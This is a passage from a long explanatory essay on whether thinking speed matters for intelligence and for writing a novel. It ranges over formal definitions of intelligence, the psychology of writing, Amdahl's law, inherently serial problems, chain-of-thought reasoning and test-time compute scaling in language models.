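A test of memory comes closer to the demands of writing a novel. The system reads a 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots, then answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-5 got no points for storing such memories. But language models, like novelists, can reread earlier chapters, and a 90,000-word manuscript fits in the 200,000 tokens that some models can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of a large working memory a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Even if the manuscript fits, the notes, abandoned drafts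 and reasons for each change might not.

### Definitions that leave speed out

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They considered adding speed but decided against it. They argue that speed is partly a mental ability, because a system with a good strategy reaches the answer sooner, but that it also depends on hardware and network connections.

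They still want researchers to measure speed on every kind of task. A self-driving car has to spot hazards quickly, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Reporting speed this way seems right, because it would show whether a system is slow at everything or only at some tasks, such as handling images.

Speed can still affect test scores even if it is left off the list, however. Burnell and colleagues plan to compare each system with a sample of adults who do the same tasks under the same conditions. If those conditions include a time limit, a slow system will score badly on reasoning even if it reasons well. Gonthier's students became less accurate when he set time limits, so a limit can lower the human scores too.

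Burnell and colleagues published their framework without scores for any real model. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, including learning and attention. Creativity is not one of the framework's faculties, because Burnell and colleagues think it may be too hard to judge objectively. Neither their framework nor the one by Hendrycks and colleagues would directly test whether a system can write a good novel.

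One of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, is a co-author of the framework. He had already published a definition with no place for speed in 2007, with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They imagined an *agent*, any system that acts, in an *environment* that responds with observations and rewards. The agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. For each environment $\mu$, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent scores well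 by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones.

The formula has no term for the agent's computing time. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent acts, like the simulated world that pauses for Dennett's slow machine. An agent that needed a century for each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves in a second each.

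Hutter had already described an ideal agent, called AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score on this measure. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In one sense, the program for perfect intelligence is known, but no computer could run it exactly, however long it had. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. If *l* is only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, then even with *t* = 1, a machine performing 10^15 steps a second would take 40 million years to act once.

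McCarthy's side of the 1976 dispute could not cite AIXI as a program that lacked only a fast computer, because the slow-demonstration test can never be run on it. A definition that ignores time altogether treats a somewhat slow program the same as one that would never finish.

### Formal penalties for time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity in the 1970s that does include running time. Suppose that a program *p* produces an output *x*, is $\ell(p)$ bits long and takes $t(p)$ steps. The *Levin complexity* of *x* is the smallest possible value of length plus the logarithm of running time:

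$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\left[\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\right]$$

A program that stores and prints the first million digits of π needs about 3.3 million bits. A program that calculates them might need 1,000 bits and 10^12 steps. The base-2 logarithm of 10^12 is about 40, so adding the second program's length to the logarithm of its steps gives a total of only about 1,040, even though it does far more work than the first.

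Every doubling of the running time adds just one bit. The penalty is this small because Levin was interested in how long a blind search takes to find a program. A search that tries all programs, giving more time to short ones, will find one of length $\ell$ and running time *t* after roughly $2^{\ell} \times t$ steps, whose logarithm is $\ell + \log_2 t$.

Applying the formula to Moravec's argument shows how little speed helps a completely blind search. A machine a million times faster can find programs about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is two or three characters of text. Faster machines help researchers much more than this because researchers already have some idea of where to look.

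Replacing $K(\mu)$ with Levin's measure in Legg and Hutter's formula would reduce the weight of environments that take a long time to simulate, but it would not penalise a slow agent. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe accounted for both kinds of time in their 2010 *anytime intelligence test* by rating each environment's complexity with a version of Levin's measure and timing the agent with a real clock. A slow agent gets fewer turns before time runs out, so it has fewer chances to learn how the environment works and earn rewards.

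Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted their test to work for very slow subjects as well as very fast ones. It starts with short exercises in very simple environments and moves on to longer, harder ones. The examiner can stop at any moment and get an estimate of the subject's ability, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. A slow subject may do badly in the early exercises only because it has no time to respond, but later ones may be long enough to show what it can do. The result therefore depends partly on how long the examiner will wait. An hour's test would show almost nothing about a subject that needed years to write a novel.

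### Slow proofs and exhaustive search

The best argument against counting speed is that a correct answer is correct however long it took. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing whether it took a week or thirty years to write. If a machine took thirty years to prove a theorem that no one else had been able to prove, it would be strange to deny that it could do mathematics at a human level.

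A simple program can list every possible formal proof in order of length and check each one mechanically. With unlimited time, this exhaustive search will find a proof of any theorem that has one. The proof is as good as any other, but few people would call the program a brilliant mathematician. Without some limit on time, a test based only on results cannot distinguish this program from a real mathematician.

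Exhaustive search is even less useful for fiction, because no program can check mechanically whether a novel is good. There are also far too many possible novels for any real computer to search. At one bit per character, there are about 2^500,000 plausible English texts the length of a 100,000-word novel, a number with about 150,000 digits. Even a time limit of a billion years would rule out searching them all. A definition therefore needs some time limit, but for a novel that limit can be far longer than any human author takes.

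Dennett's point that a mind too slow to act is of no practical use supports a much tighter time limit for tasks such as driving than for writing, so no single speed requirement suits both. A definition could give each task its own deadline, perhaps half a second for starting to brake and several years for a novel, and judge only the quality of what the system does within it. GPT-5's slowness with images would then count heavily against it as a driver but not at all as a novelist.

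## What limits people who write at length

Writing a novel takes far longer than typing it. Psychologists have studied what writers do with the extra time, mostly by watching students write essays, because a novel takes too long to write in a laboratory.

### Planning, wording and reviewing

The psychologist John Hayes and the writing researcher Linda Flower proposed the best-known model of writing in 1980. It divides writing into *planning* (coming up with ideas and organising them), *translating* (putting the ideas into sentences) and *reviewing* (rereading and correcting the result). A manuscript goes from notes to a first draft to later drafts, but the writer keeps switching between all three activities at every stage. *Working Memory in Written Composition* (Kellogg, Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) explains this. For example, a novelist halfway through a line of dialogue may realise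 that the character would never say it, and go back to planning the scene.

Hayes later added working memory to the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, calling its absence an obvious oversight. He also added motivation and *transcription*, the physical work of getting words onto the page, and stopped treating planning and reviewing as separate processes. The three-part division is therefore a convenient description of what writers do, but the mind may not be organised that way.

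### The working memory that writing needs

In 1996 the psychologist Ronald Kellogg combined the Hayes and Flower model with Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, which has three parts. The *central executive* directs attention. The *phonological loop* holds words as inner speech for a few seconds, and the *visuo-spatial sketchpad* holds images and layouts. Kellogg split reviewing into reading and editing, and added two steps for moving the hands:

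| Process | Central executive | Inner speech | Mental images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translating ideas into sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading the text so far | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editing | Yes | No | No |
| Programming hand movements | A little in adults, a lot in young children | No | No |
| Carrying out the movements | No | No | No |

Researchers can test such a model by having people repeat a word such as "tap" aloud while they write. This occupies their inner speech, so their sentences should get worse if translating ideas into words depends on it.

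Kellogg and his co-authors reviewed 17 years of research on the model. They found strong support for its main claim, that planning, translating and reviewing all depend on the central executive, and good evidence that translating also needs verbal working memory. They found less support for two other claims. Editing may need inner speech, contrary to the model, and planning uses mental images only when the ideas are concrete. A novelist planning a chase through a house probably has to picture the rooms, but may not need an image to work out why a marriage is failing.

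The main activities of writing share one limited supply of attention, so a writer who is struggling with one has less left for the others.

### Telling, reshaping and crafting

In 1987, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia described two ways of writing, based partly on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. In *knowledge-telling*, the writer thinks of something to say and writes it down. Children mostly write like this, and their texts more or less restate their thoughts. In *knowledge-transforming*, writing changes what the writer thinks. Someone explaining why a holiday went wrong may realize three paragraphs in that the fault was their own, and have to rewrite the beginning. Text written this way greatly condenses the thinking behind it.

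In *Training writing skills*, Kellogg (2008) added a third stage for professionals, *knowledge-crafting*, which he admitted was more speculative. A writer at this stage keeps track of what they mean, what the text says, and what a reader will make of it. Keeping track of all three is hard. In a detective story, for example, the author knows who the murderer is, the text mentions a muddy shoe, and the reader has to notice the shoe without guessing the ending.

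Kellogg estimated that reaching this stage takes more than two decades of growing up, teaching and practice. He compared writers to violinists. The best violinists had practised alone for over 10,000 hours, a less expert group for 7,500 and amateurs for 1,500. The comparison doesn't prove that practice made the difference, because talented players may also be keener to practise.

Experience also changes how people revise. In a 1980 study that Kellogg describes, Nancy Sommers found that experienced writers made deep changes to the structure of their drafts, while first-year college students mostly replaced one word with another. But in a later experiment, students revised better after only eight minutes of instruction on making larger changes. Kellogg took this to mean that the students already knew how to revise but were saving their limited attention for other things. That may be so, but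 the instruction more likely changed what they were trying to do, since eight minutes of advice can't have given them more working memory or faster brains.

A novelist must also remember the draft. Nobody can hold 100,000 words in working memory, so novelists depend on long-term memory and the manuscript. At 250 words a minute, rereading the book takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Ten rereadings would use less than 7 per cent of a 1,000-hour budget, so looking things up takes fairly little time.

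Judging the draft is harder, because authors tend to read what they meant to write. Kellogg and his co-authors suggest that writers have already planned and worded their own text, so they need less working memory than usual to read it and miss mistakes as a result. Novelists who put a draft away for several months do so partly to forget it, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten that wait unless they also forgot faster.

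Experience may compensate for some slowness. Kellogg raised the apparent paradox that older professional writers keep working even though working memory declines with age, as mental speed also does. His general account suggests they can do so because an expert can quickly retrieve from long-term memory what a beginner has to hold in mind. *From novice to expert* (2011) similarly argues that fluency with language helps young writers cope with the limits of working memory, and that extensive knowledge then lets them go further.

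### Bursts of writing and slow handwriting

People write in bursts. Ann Chenoweth and John Hayes defined one kind of burst as the language a writer produces between two pauses of at least two seconds. Another kind ends when the writer stops to revise. *Methodological advances in investigating L2 writing processes* reports that Chenoweth and Hayes found in 2001 that people write in shorter bursts in a second language than in their first, and that the length depends on their experience with the second language. People use the same hands in both languages, so most of the difference probably comes from finding words and building sentences. Writers can therefore get faster at this through practice, with no change in their basic mental speed.

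The physical act of writing does limit young children. They have to think about how to form each letter and spell each word, which can use up the capacity of the central executive, the part of working memory that controls attention. According to the research that Kellogg and his co-authors review, children in this position have too little attention left for planning and building sentences, and they make little effort to edit.

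A child who writes slowly also has to remember the sentence for longer. *On the Effects of Disfluency in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Medimorec, 2017) cites figures showing that adults write by hand at about 23 words a minute, so a ten-word clause takes them about 26 seconds. A child who managed five words a minute would need two minutes. Inner speech fades within seconds unless the person keeps repeating it. An adult can repeat it while writing, because the hand works almost automatically, but a child who is wondering how to spell "because" may forget the end of the sentence.

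Something similar can happen to practised writers. Medimorec describes a 2009 experiment in which Thierry Olive and colleagues asked people to write essays either in their usual handwriting or in unfamiliar joined-up capitals. People using the capitals wrote more slowly and reacted more slowly to a second task, a sign that writing took more effort. Their sentences were shorter, and judges rated their essays lower. But the capitals were both slow and difficult to write, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the essays worse.

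### Typing with one hand

In *Effects of disfluency in writing*, Medimorec and Risko (2016) tried to slow people down without making them think much harder. In three experiments, students typed essays with one hand or both. In a fourth, published in 2017, everyone used both hands, but the software enforced a gap of at least a tenth of a second between keystrokes for half of the students. Medimorec's thesis gives details of all four.

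A computer program measured how varied the vocabulary was and how common the words were in ordinary English. The last two columns of the table give the difference between slowed and normal typing in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Students | Time per keystroke, normal and slowed | More varied vocabulary | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand, 50-minute narrative essay | 103 | 171 and 298 ms | 0.41 | 0.72 |
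| One hand, two 25-minute narrative essays | 75 | 163 and 324 ms | About 0 | About 0 |
| One hand, 50-minute argument | 117 | 189 and 331 ms | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Software delay, 50-minute argument | 200 | 223 and 302 ms | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The vocabulary measure in the table adjusts for essay length, and the 0.21 in the last row is not statistically significant. A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, did rise significantly in that experiment. It also rose in the experiment where the one-handed essays were about 50 words shorter, but that result means little because this ratio tends to be higher in shorter texts.

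The changes were small. Across the two longer one-handed experiments, the typical word in a slowed essay was about 10 per cent less common than in a normal one. Medimorec and Risko suggest that rare words take longer to come to mind, so a slower typist has time to think of them before settling for a common one. One-handed typing added about two thirds of a second to a five-letter word. In a later analysis of the keystroke records, one-handed typists did not pause significantly more often or make significantly more revisions, which supports this explanation by ruling out an obvious alternative.

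The theory doesn't easily explain the failure with shorter essays. Medimorec suggests that 25 minutes was too little time to get used to typing with one hand. Students in that experiment found one-handed typing more mentally demanding and more frustrating, while those in the first experiment reported only more physical effort. He proposed this explanation after seeing the results and calls it speculative, but it fits the handwriting research, in which slow writing does harm when it also takes a lot of attention.

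The larger doubt is whether slowing the typists improved their essays. Nobody graded the essays in the first three experiments. Medimorec and Risko inferred an improvement from earlier research in which essays with rarer and more varied words tended to get higher marks. In the fourth experiment, trained raters who didn't know which typists had been slowed graded the essays on a six-point scale. The average was 4.24 with normal typing and 4.19 with the delay. Given the spread of the marks, the delay's true effect probably lies between a loss of 0.17 points and a gain of 0.07.

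The slowed students also wrote 43 fewer words on average, and longer essays got higher marks. The correlation between length and marks suggests that 43 words were worth about 0.06 points, which would explain the whole shortfall in the slowed students' marks. Adjusting for length would therefore reveal almost no benefit from slower typing. The raters did not agree very closely, so a small improvement remains possible. On this evidence, slower typing made the vocabulary slightly richer without making the essays noticeably better or worse.

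Typing takes up only part of the time spent writing, which helps explain why slowing it does so little damage. In the two longer one-handed experiments, each keystroke took 75 per cent longer with one hand, but the essays were only 8 per cent shorter. At about six keystrokes a word, including the space, typing the final text would take roughly 12 minutes with two hands and 19 with one. Students who used the full 50 minutes therefore spent more than half of it on something else, even when typing with one hand. (They had a target of 500 words, so some of them may simply have stopped when they had written enough.)

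### When slowness makes a writer lose the thought

Slow handwriting harms children's texts, but slow typing left students' essays about as good as before. This is probably because the children lose thoughts before they can write them down, and the students mostly don't. Losing thoughts this way is Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism, in which the result of one step fades before a later step can use it.

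Writing on paper limits the harm done by slowness, because the writer only has to remember a thought until it is written down. A novelist who is too slow to keep up with their own inner speech has trouble with each phrase, but the trouble doesn't build up over the length of the book, because the earlier chapters are already on paper.

A manuscript leaves out much of the thinking behind it, such as why one scene comes before another or which endings the author has already rejected. Notes can preserve some of this. But to notice that a kind remark in chapter 3 makes a betrayal in chapter 20 unbelievable, the author has to think about both at once, and they won't go back to check a remark they don't suspect is a problem. Knowledge of the book and of people probably helps more than speed, because it helps the author know which two passages to compare.

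### Why later ideas tend to be better

Psychologists have known since 1957 that in tests of divergent thinking, people's later ideas are usually more creative than their earlier ones. The traditional explanation is that thinking of one thing gradually activates related things in memory, so remote and original ideas take longer to reach. On that view, a faster mind should reach the good ideas sooner.

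*Why do ideas get more creative across time?* (Beaty and Silvia, 2012) tested this explanation on 133 students, who had ten minutes to type creative uses for a brick. A computer recorded the time of each idea. Three raters scored the ideas for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them or when. The students averaged 13.6 ideas each, most of them in the first few minutes. The ideas' creativity rose steeply with time and levelled off slightly towards the end.

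The students also took six reasoning tests, and time made less difference to those who did well on them. Their first ideas were already fairly good. They typed their first idea no later than anyone else (the correlation was −.04), so they hadn't been waiting in silence for the obvious ideas to pass.

Beaty and Silvia concluded that later ideas improve largely because people switch strategies. They cited a study by Ken Gilhooly and colleagues in which about 97 per cent of participants began by recalling uses they already knew, such as building a wall. Many never tried anything else. The more creative ideas came from other strategies, such as mentally taking the object apart and finding uses for the parts. Strong reasoners may give up on a poor strategy sooner, or start with a better one.

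The evidence for this is indirect, because Beaty and Silvia did not record which strategies their own students used. They also wrote that the effect of time was practically absent in the most intelligent students, which seems a little strong. By their estimates, an idea's creativity score rose by 0.112 for each minute that passed, and this rise shrank by 0.042 for each unit of reasoning ability. It would reach zero at

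$$\frac{0.112}{0.042} \approx 2.7$$

units above the average, where a unit is at least one standard deviation. Fewer than one student in a sample of 133 would be expected to score that high, so time probably still helped nearly everyone a little.

The result suggests how extra time can improve a book, though listing uses for a brick for ten minutes is very different from writing a novel. With more time, a writer can notice that the first plot is the obvious one and look for another in a different way. Someone who never changes strategy may just list more ways to use bricks in walls, and working faster would produce the same list sooner. A novelist who is good at recognizing stale ideas may reach an original one in less time without thinking faster.

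### How long some novels took

Anthony Trollope wrote in his *Autobiography* (1883) that he worked with his watch in front of him and required himself to write 250 words every quarter of an hour. He worked for three hours each morning and spent the first half-hour rereading the previous day's work. At that rate he could write about 2,500 words a day, or a 100,000-word novel in 40 mornings.

Georges Simenon was quicker still. He told the *Paris Review* in 1955 that he wrote a chapter a day, and that his novels were short partly because he couldn't keep going for more than about eleven days. He lived as his main character while he wrote, and it exhausted him. A 40,000-word novel written in eleven days would mean about 3,600 words a day.

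James Joyce dated *Ulysses* 1914–1921 on its last page. The book has about 265,000 words, which is only about 100 a day over seven years.

By these figures, Simenon wrote about 35 times faster than Joyce, adjusted for book length. The fastest and slowest participants in Borter and colleagues' reaction-time study differed by less than a factor of three. Mental speed therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two novelists, unless they were far more unusual than anyone in that sample. They wanted to write different kinds of books and worked in different ways. Joyce's figure also covers every day of those seven years, including days he didn't write, while Simenon's leaves out any time he spent thinking about a story before he began typing.

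These cases show that people can write admired novels at very different speeds, but not whether Joyce would have written a worse book in two years or Simenon a better one in twenty. Three famous authors are also a misleading sample, because readers have forgotten most of the bad novels that other people wrote at the same speeds. Comparing the quick and slow books of a single author would be more informative. Even then, the author might have written a book quickly because the idea was good from the start, in which case the speed would be a result of the quality.

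Faster hands might have helped some of these writers more than others. Trollope's quota comes to about 17 words a minute, close to the 23 that adults manage by hand, so his pen was moving most of the time. Joyce's pen was idle for most of his working time. His friend Frank Budgen recalled in *James Joyce and the Making of 'Ulysses'* (1934) that Joyce once spent a whole day on two sentences, looking for the right order for words he already had. The sentences have six and nine words, which can be arranged in 720 and 362,880 orders respectively. A computer could list all of these in under a second, but Joyce would still have had to choose among them.

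## When steps must be done in order, and what extra thinking time buys

Throughput can replace serial speed only when the work can be divided. A thousand computers could list the 362,880 possible orders of Joyce's nine-word sentence about a thousand times faster than one could, because no order depends on any other. They would help much less with a chain of sentences in which each one depends on the last.

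### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer architect at IBM, raised this problem with engineers who wanted to build fast computers by connecting many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions in the programs of the day managed data, and these instructions apparently had to run in order. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Data management alone would then limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

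His paper contains no equations, but the argument is now known as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a task's running time can be divided among *n* processors, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Suppose a task takes one processor ten hours, and one hour of that work has to be done in order. Ten processors finish in 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times faster, and a hundred finish in 1.09 hours, which is 9.2 times faster. Adding more processors can't shorten the hour of ordered work, so the task can never run more than ten times faster.

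Real programs often do worse, because processors also have to coordinate and share resources. *Parallel Performance Basics*, part of the online textbook *Dive into Systems*, describes a counting program that, on a four-core computer, ran only about three times faster with eight threads than with one.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson objected that people who get a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem on it, and that the part that grows is usually the part that can be divided among processors. Three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories spent 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of their time on steps that had to be done in order. By Amdahl's law, 1,024 processors should have made them only about 110 to 200 times faster. Gustafson's group enlarged the problems to fit the machine and reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times, compared with the time one processor would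 have needed for the larger problems.

A novelist could use Amdahl's law to estimate how much sooner she could finish the book with helpers, and Gustafson's argument to estimate how much more work, such as extra versions of each chapter, could go into it by the same date.

### Problems with no shortcut

Some work looks serial but isn't. Dive into Systems gives the Fibonacci numbers as an example of a calculation that is very difficult to divide, because each number is the sum of the two before it. But mathematicians know formulas that jump from the *k*-th number to the 2*k*-th:

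$$F_{2k} = F_k\,(2F_{k+1} - F_k) \qquad F_{2k+1} = F_k^2 + F_{k+1}^2$$

With the right formulas, the thousandth Fibonacci number takes about ten rounds of calculation instead of nearly a thousand. Showing that a problem's steps must be done in order requires ruling out every such shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (July 2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that many important problems have no such shortcut. They hypothesize that progress in reasoning, making a series of decisions, and predicting systems that change over time requires more steps done in order, not just more parallel computation. They use Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others.

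Their definition uses a network of simple logic gates. The network's width is how many gates work at the same time, and its depth is the longest chain of gates that must work one after another. A problem with an input of size *N* is *parallel* if some network can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of *N* and a depth no faster than a fixed power of log *N*. If the depth is $(\log_2 N)^2$, for example, an input of a million items needs a chain of only about 400 gates. A problem that no such network can solve is *inherently serial*.

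One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. Each cell's new colour depends only on its old colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight short rules describe the whole system. The problem is to predict the colour of a particular cell after *N* steps. The other examples are predicting where colliding billiard balls will be at a later time, choosing actions over a long series of moves, and answering mathematical questions in which each calculation uses earlier results.

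Rule 110's cells can imitate any computer program, so a parallel shortcut for predicting a distant step would also give a shortcut for every program that runs in a reasonable time. The same applies to billiard balls, which can act as a computer if someone arranges them suitably. Therefore, either these problems have no parallel shortcut, or every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently has one. Most computer scientists find the second very hard to believe, but nobody has disproved it.

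The case that mathematical questions must be solved in sequence is weaker. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues note that a school arithmetic problem resembles a network of calculations, and that evaluating such networks in general is as hard to parallelise as Rule 110. They conclude only that answering these questions is "likely inherently serial".

Widening a model adds calculations that run in parallel, so it doesn't lengthen the chain of sequential steps. A shallow model can sometimes compensate by storing answers, but the storage it needs soon becomes impossibly large. Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly and asks for their final order. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cups, so a table of every series of ten shuffles would have 120^10 entries, or about 6 × 10^20. A better method combines the shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which handles 1,024 shuffles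 in ten rounds. The problem is therefore only weakly serial, but longer series still need more rounds.

Some practical evidence also supports depth. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid in which a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096.

The theory covers the general form of a problem, including its hardest cases. Many cases that people meet in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

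### Layers, tokens and written-out reasoning

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which consist of a fixed stack of layers. To produce a token, a transformer sends the text so far through every layer once, in order, and cannot repeat them if the question is hard. A model with 96 layers therefore performs 96 layers' worth of sequential steps for each token, whether it is finishing a nursery rhyme or solving an equation.

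A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a result from the last layer can go back into the first. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle needs to work out only one shuffle at a time. Over 32,768 tokens, a model with 96 layers takes about 3.1 million steps, one after another.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with *T* steps of written reasoning can carry out any calculation that a network of *T* logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks, three of which computer scientists believe to be serial. On those three, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed completely, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers. *The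 Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that the reasoning must get longer as the problem grows. If its length increases only with the logarithm of the input's length, it gives the transformer little extra power.

These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. Training may not find those parameters, and the parts of the theory differ in how firmly mathematicians have established them:

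| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each token | True by design |
| *T* written steps can carry out any network of *T* gates | Proved |
| Written steps add power when a transformer has a fixed depth and rounds its numbers to a fixed precision | Proved |
| A fixed-depth transformer with more precise numbers cannot track an unlimited series of cup shuffles in one pass | Depends on an unproved conjecture |
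| Rule 110 and colliding balls have no parallel shortcut | Depends on the unproved assumption that some efficiently solvable problems are inherently serial |
| Everyday reasoning is inherently serial | A hypothesis, even if that assumption is true |

Counting layers also allows a rough comparison with a novelist, who can take up to 720 million neural steps in order during 1,000 hours of writing. A model with 96 layers that writes a 133,000-token draft straight through takes about 12.8 million steps, or about 1/56 as many. To match the novelist's number of steps, it would have to write about 7.5 million tokens of plans, notes and drafts, each building on what came before. At 100 tokens a second, that would take 21 hours.

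By this loose measure, a machine can match a novelist's serial depth in about a day, but one copy would need more than eleven years to match the central estimate of the novelist's total work.

### How much of a novel must be written in order

The theorems apply to problems with correct answers, so they don't establish whether writing a novel is a serial task. Most novels do require some steps to be done in order, because later chapters use what happened in earlier ones and nobody can revise a whole book before drafting it. An author can reduce the dependence between chapters by choosing a plot whose parts hardly rely on one another, such as a series of separate adventures.

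Suppose that an outline takes two weeks and each of 20 chapters takes a week to draft. Rereading the finished draft takes another week, and revising takes half a week per chapter. One writer needs 2 + 20 + 1 + 10 = 33 weeks. If the writer is a program, its owner can run 20 identical copies, but how much time they save depends on the links between chapters:

| Links between chapters | Longest chain of work | Speed-up with 20 copies |
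|---|---|---|
| Every chapter needs the one before it | 2 + 20 + 1 + 10 = 33 weeks | None |
| Four separate parts, each with five chapters that must be written in order | 2 + 5 + 1 + 2.5 = 10.5 weeks | 3.1 times |
| Every chapter needs only the outline | 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 weeks | 7.3 times |

The table assumes that the same links apply to drafting and revising. The last row matches Amdahl's law for *p* = 30/33 and *n* = 20. Even if the copies could split the chapters into ever smaller pieces, the outline and the rereading would still take three weeks, so the book could never be finished more than 11 times faster.

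How much of the work on a novel must be done in order depends largely on how much the author decides while drafting. If the author realises in chapter 3 that the heroine's sister has been lying, they may have to discard later chapters that another copy has already drafted from the outline. A more detailed outline would prevent some of this, but the author would then have to make the same decisions in order while outlining. Writers who discover the story as they draft are probably close to the first row, while a team writing a formulaic series might get close to the last row.

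Writing alternatives is easier to divide among copies. Twenty copies could each write a different opening in the week one copy takes to write one. The book would take just as long, but the author would have 20 openings to choose from.

A machine that can write all the chapters in order in 22 minutes has little need to reduce the number of sequential steps. It matters more whether taking more steps makes the book better.

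### One long attempt or many separate ones

A language model can use extra inference compute in two main ways. It can reason for longer before giving one answer (*sequential scaling*) or make several independent attempts (*parallel scaling*). The simplest parallel method is *majority voting*, which takes the most common answer as the final one.

Several comparisons favour longer reasoning. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five openly available models on three difficult reasoning tests. With the same number of tokens, attempts that built on earlier ones beat majority voting in 95.6 per cent of the configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that, on tasks requiring many steps, voting improved the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 only slightly, while spending the same number of tokens on step-by-step reasoning improved it much more.

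*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate lines of reasoning gave about 22 per cent higher accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. The results may differ because the researchers lengthened the reasoning in different ways. Sharma and Chopra had the model refine its previous attempts, whereas an instruction to keep thinking doesn't specify what to improve.

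Reasoning for longer can also stop helping. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a small model did no better on a mathematics competition when it reasoned beyond 32,000 tokens. It continued to improve when it followed several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them into one answer.

Parallel attempts have a different weakness. If each attempt has a probability *q* of being right, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

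$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts needs 229 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000, it needs about 23,000. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that, in practice, each new success often takes exponentially more computation once the easy problems have been solved, so performance levels off.

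Even then, something has to pick out the right answer. Majority voting will usually miss an answer that appears once in 100 attempts, because some wrong answer will probably appear more often.

### Picking the best of many drafts

*ParaThinker* notes that majority voting doesn't work for documents. Two copies of a model may both answer "42" to a mathematics question, but they will not write the same novel, so someone has to judge the drafts instead. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when the attempts differ in useful ways and something can reliably evaluate or combine them.

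A simple model shows how much the judge matters. Suppose that the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, and that the judge's scores correlate with true quality at *r*. The expected gain from picking the judge's favourite is *r* times the gain from picking the draft that is really best. In standard deviations of draft quality, this gives:

| Number of drafts | Gain with a poor judge (*r* = .3) | Gain with a good judge (*r* = .9) |
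|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.92 |

Choosing the best of three drafts with the good judge gains as much as choosing the best of a hundred with the poor one. With the poor judge, going from ten drafts to a thousand takes a hundred times the work and adds only half a standard deviation. If the model writes nearly the same story every time, a standard deviation is also very small, so even a perfect judge gains little by choosing among the drafts.

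Novels take a long time to judge reliably. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 667 hours to read a hundred novels of 100,000 words each. An AI judge is much faster, but then the winning draft depends on the AI's taste.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Extra thinking sometimes makes an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and is then asked how many fruits it has (always two).

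Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent. Its written reasoning shows how this happened, with the model often starting from the irrelevant numbers, considering the simple answer, and then going back to the numbers. Accuracy varied much less for OpenAI's o3.

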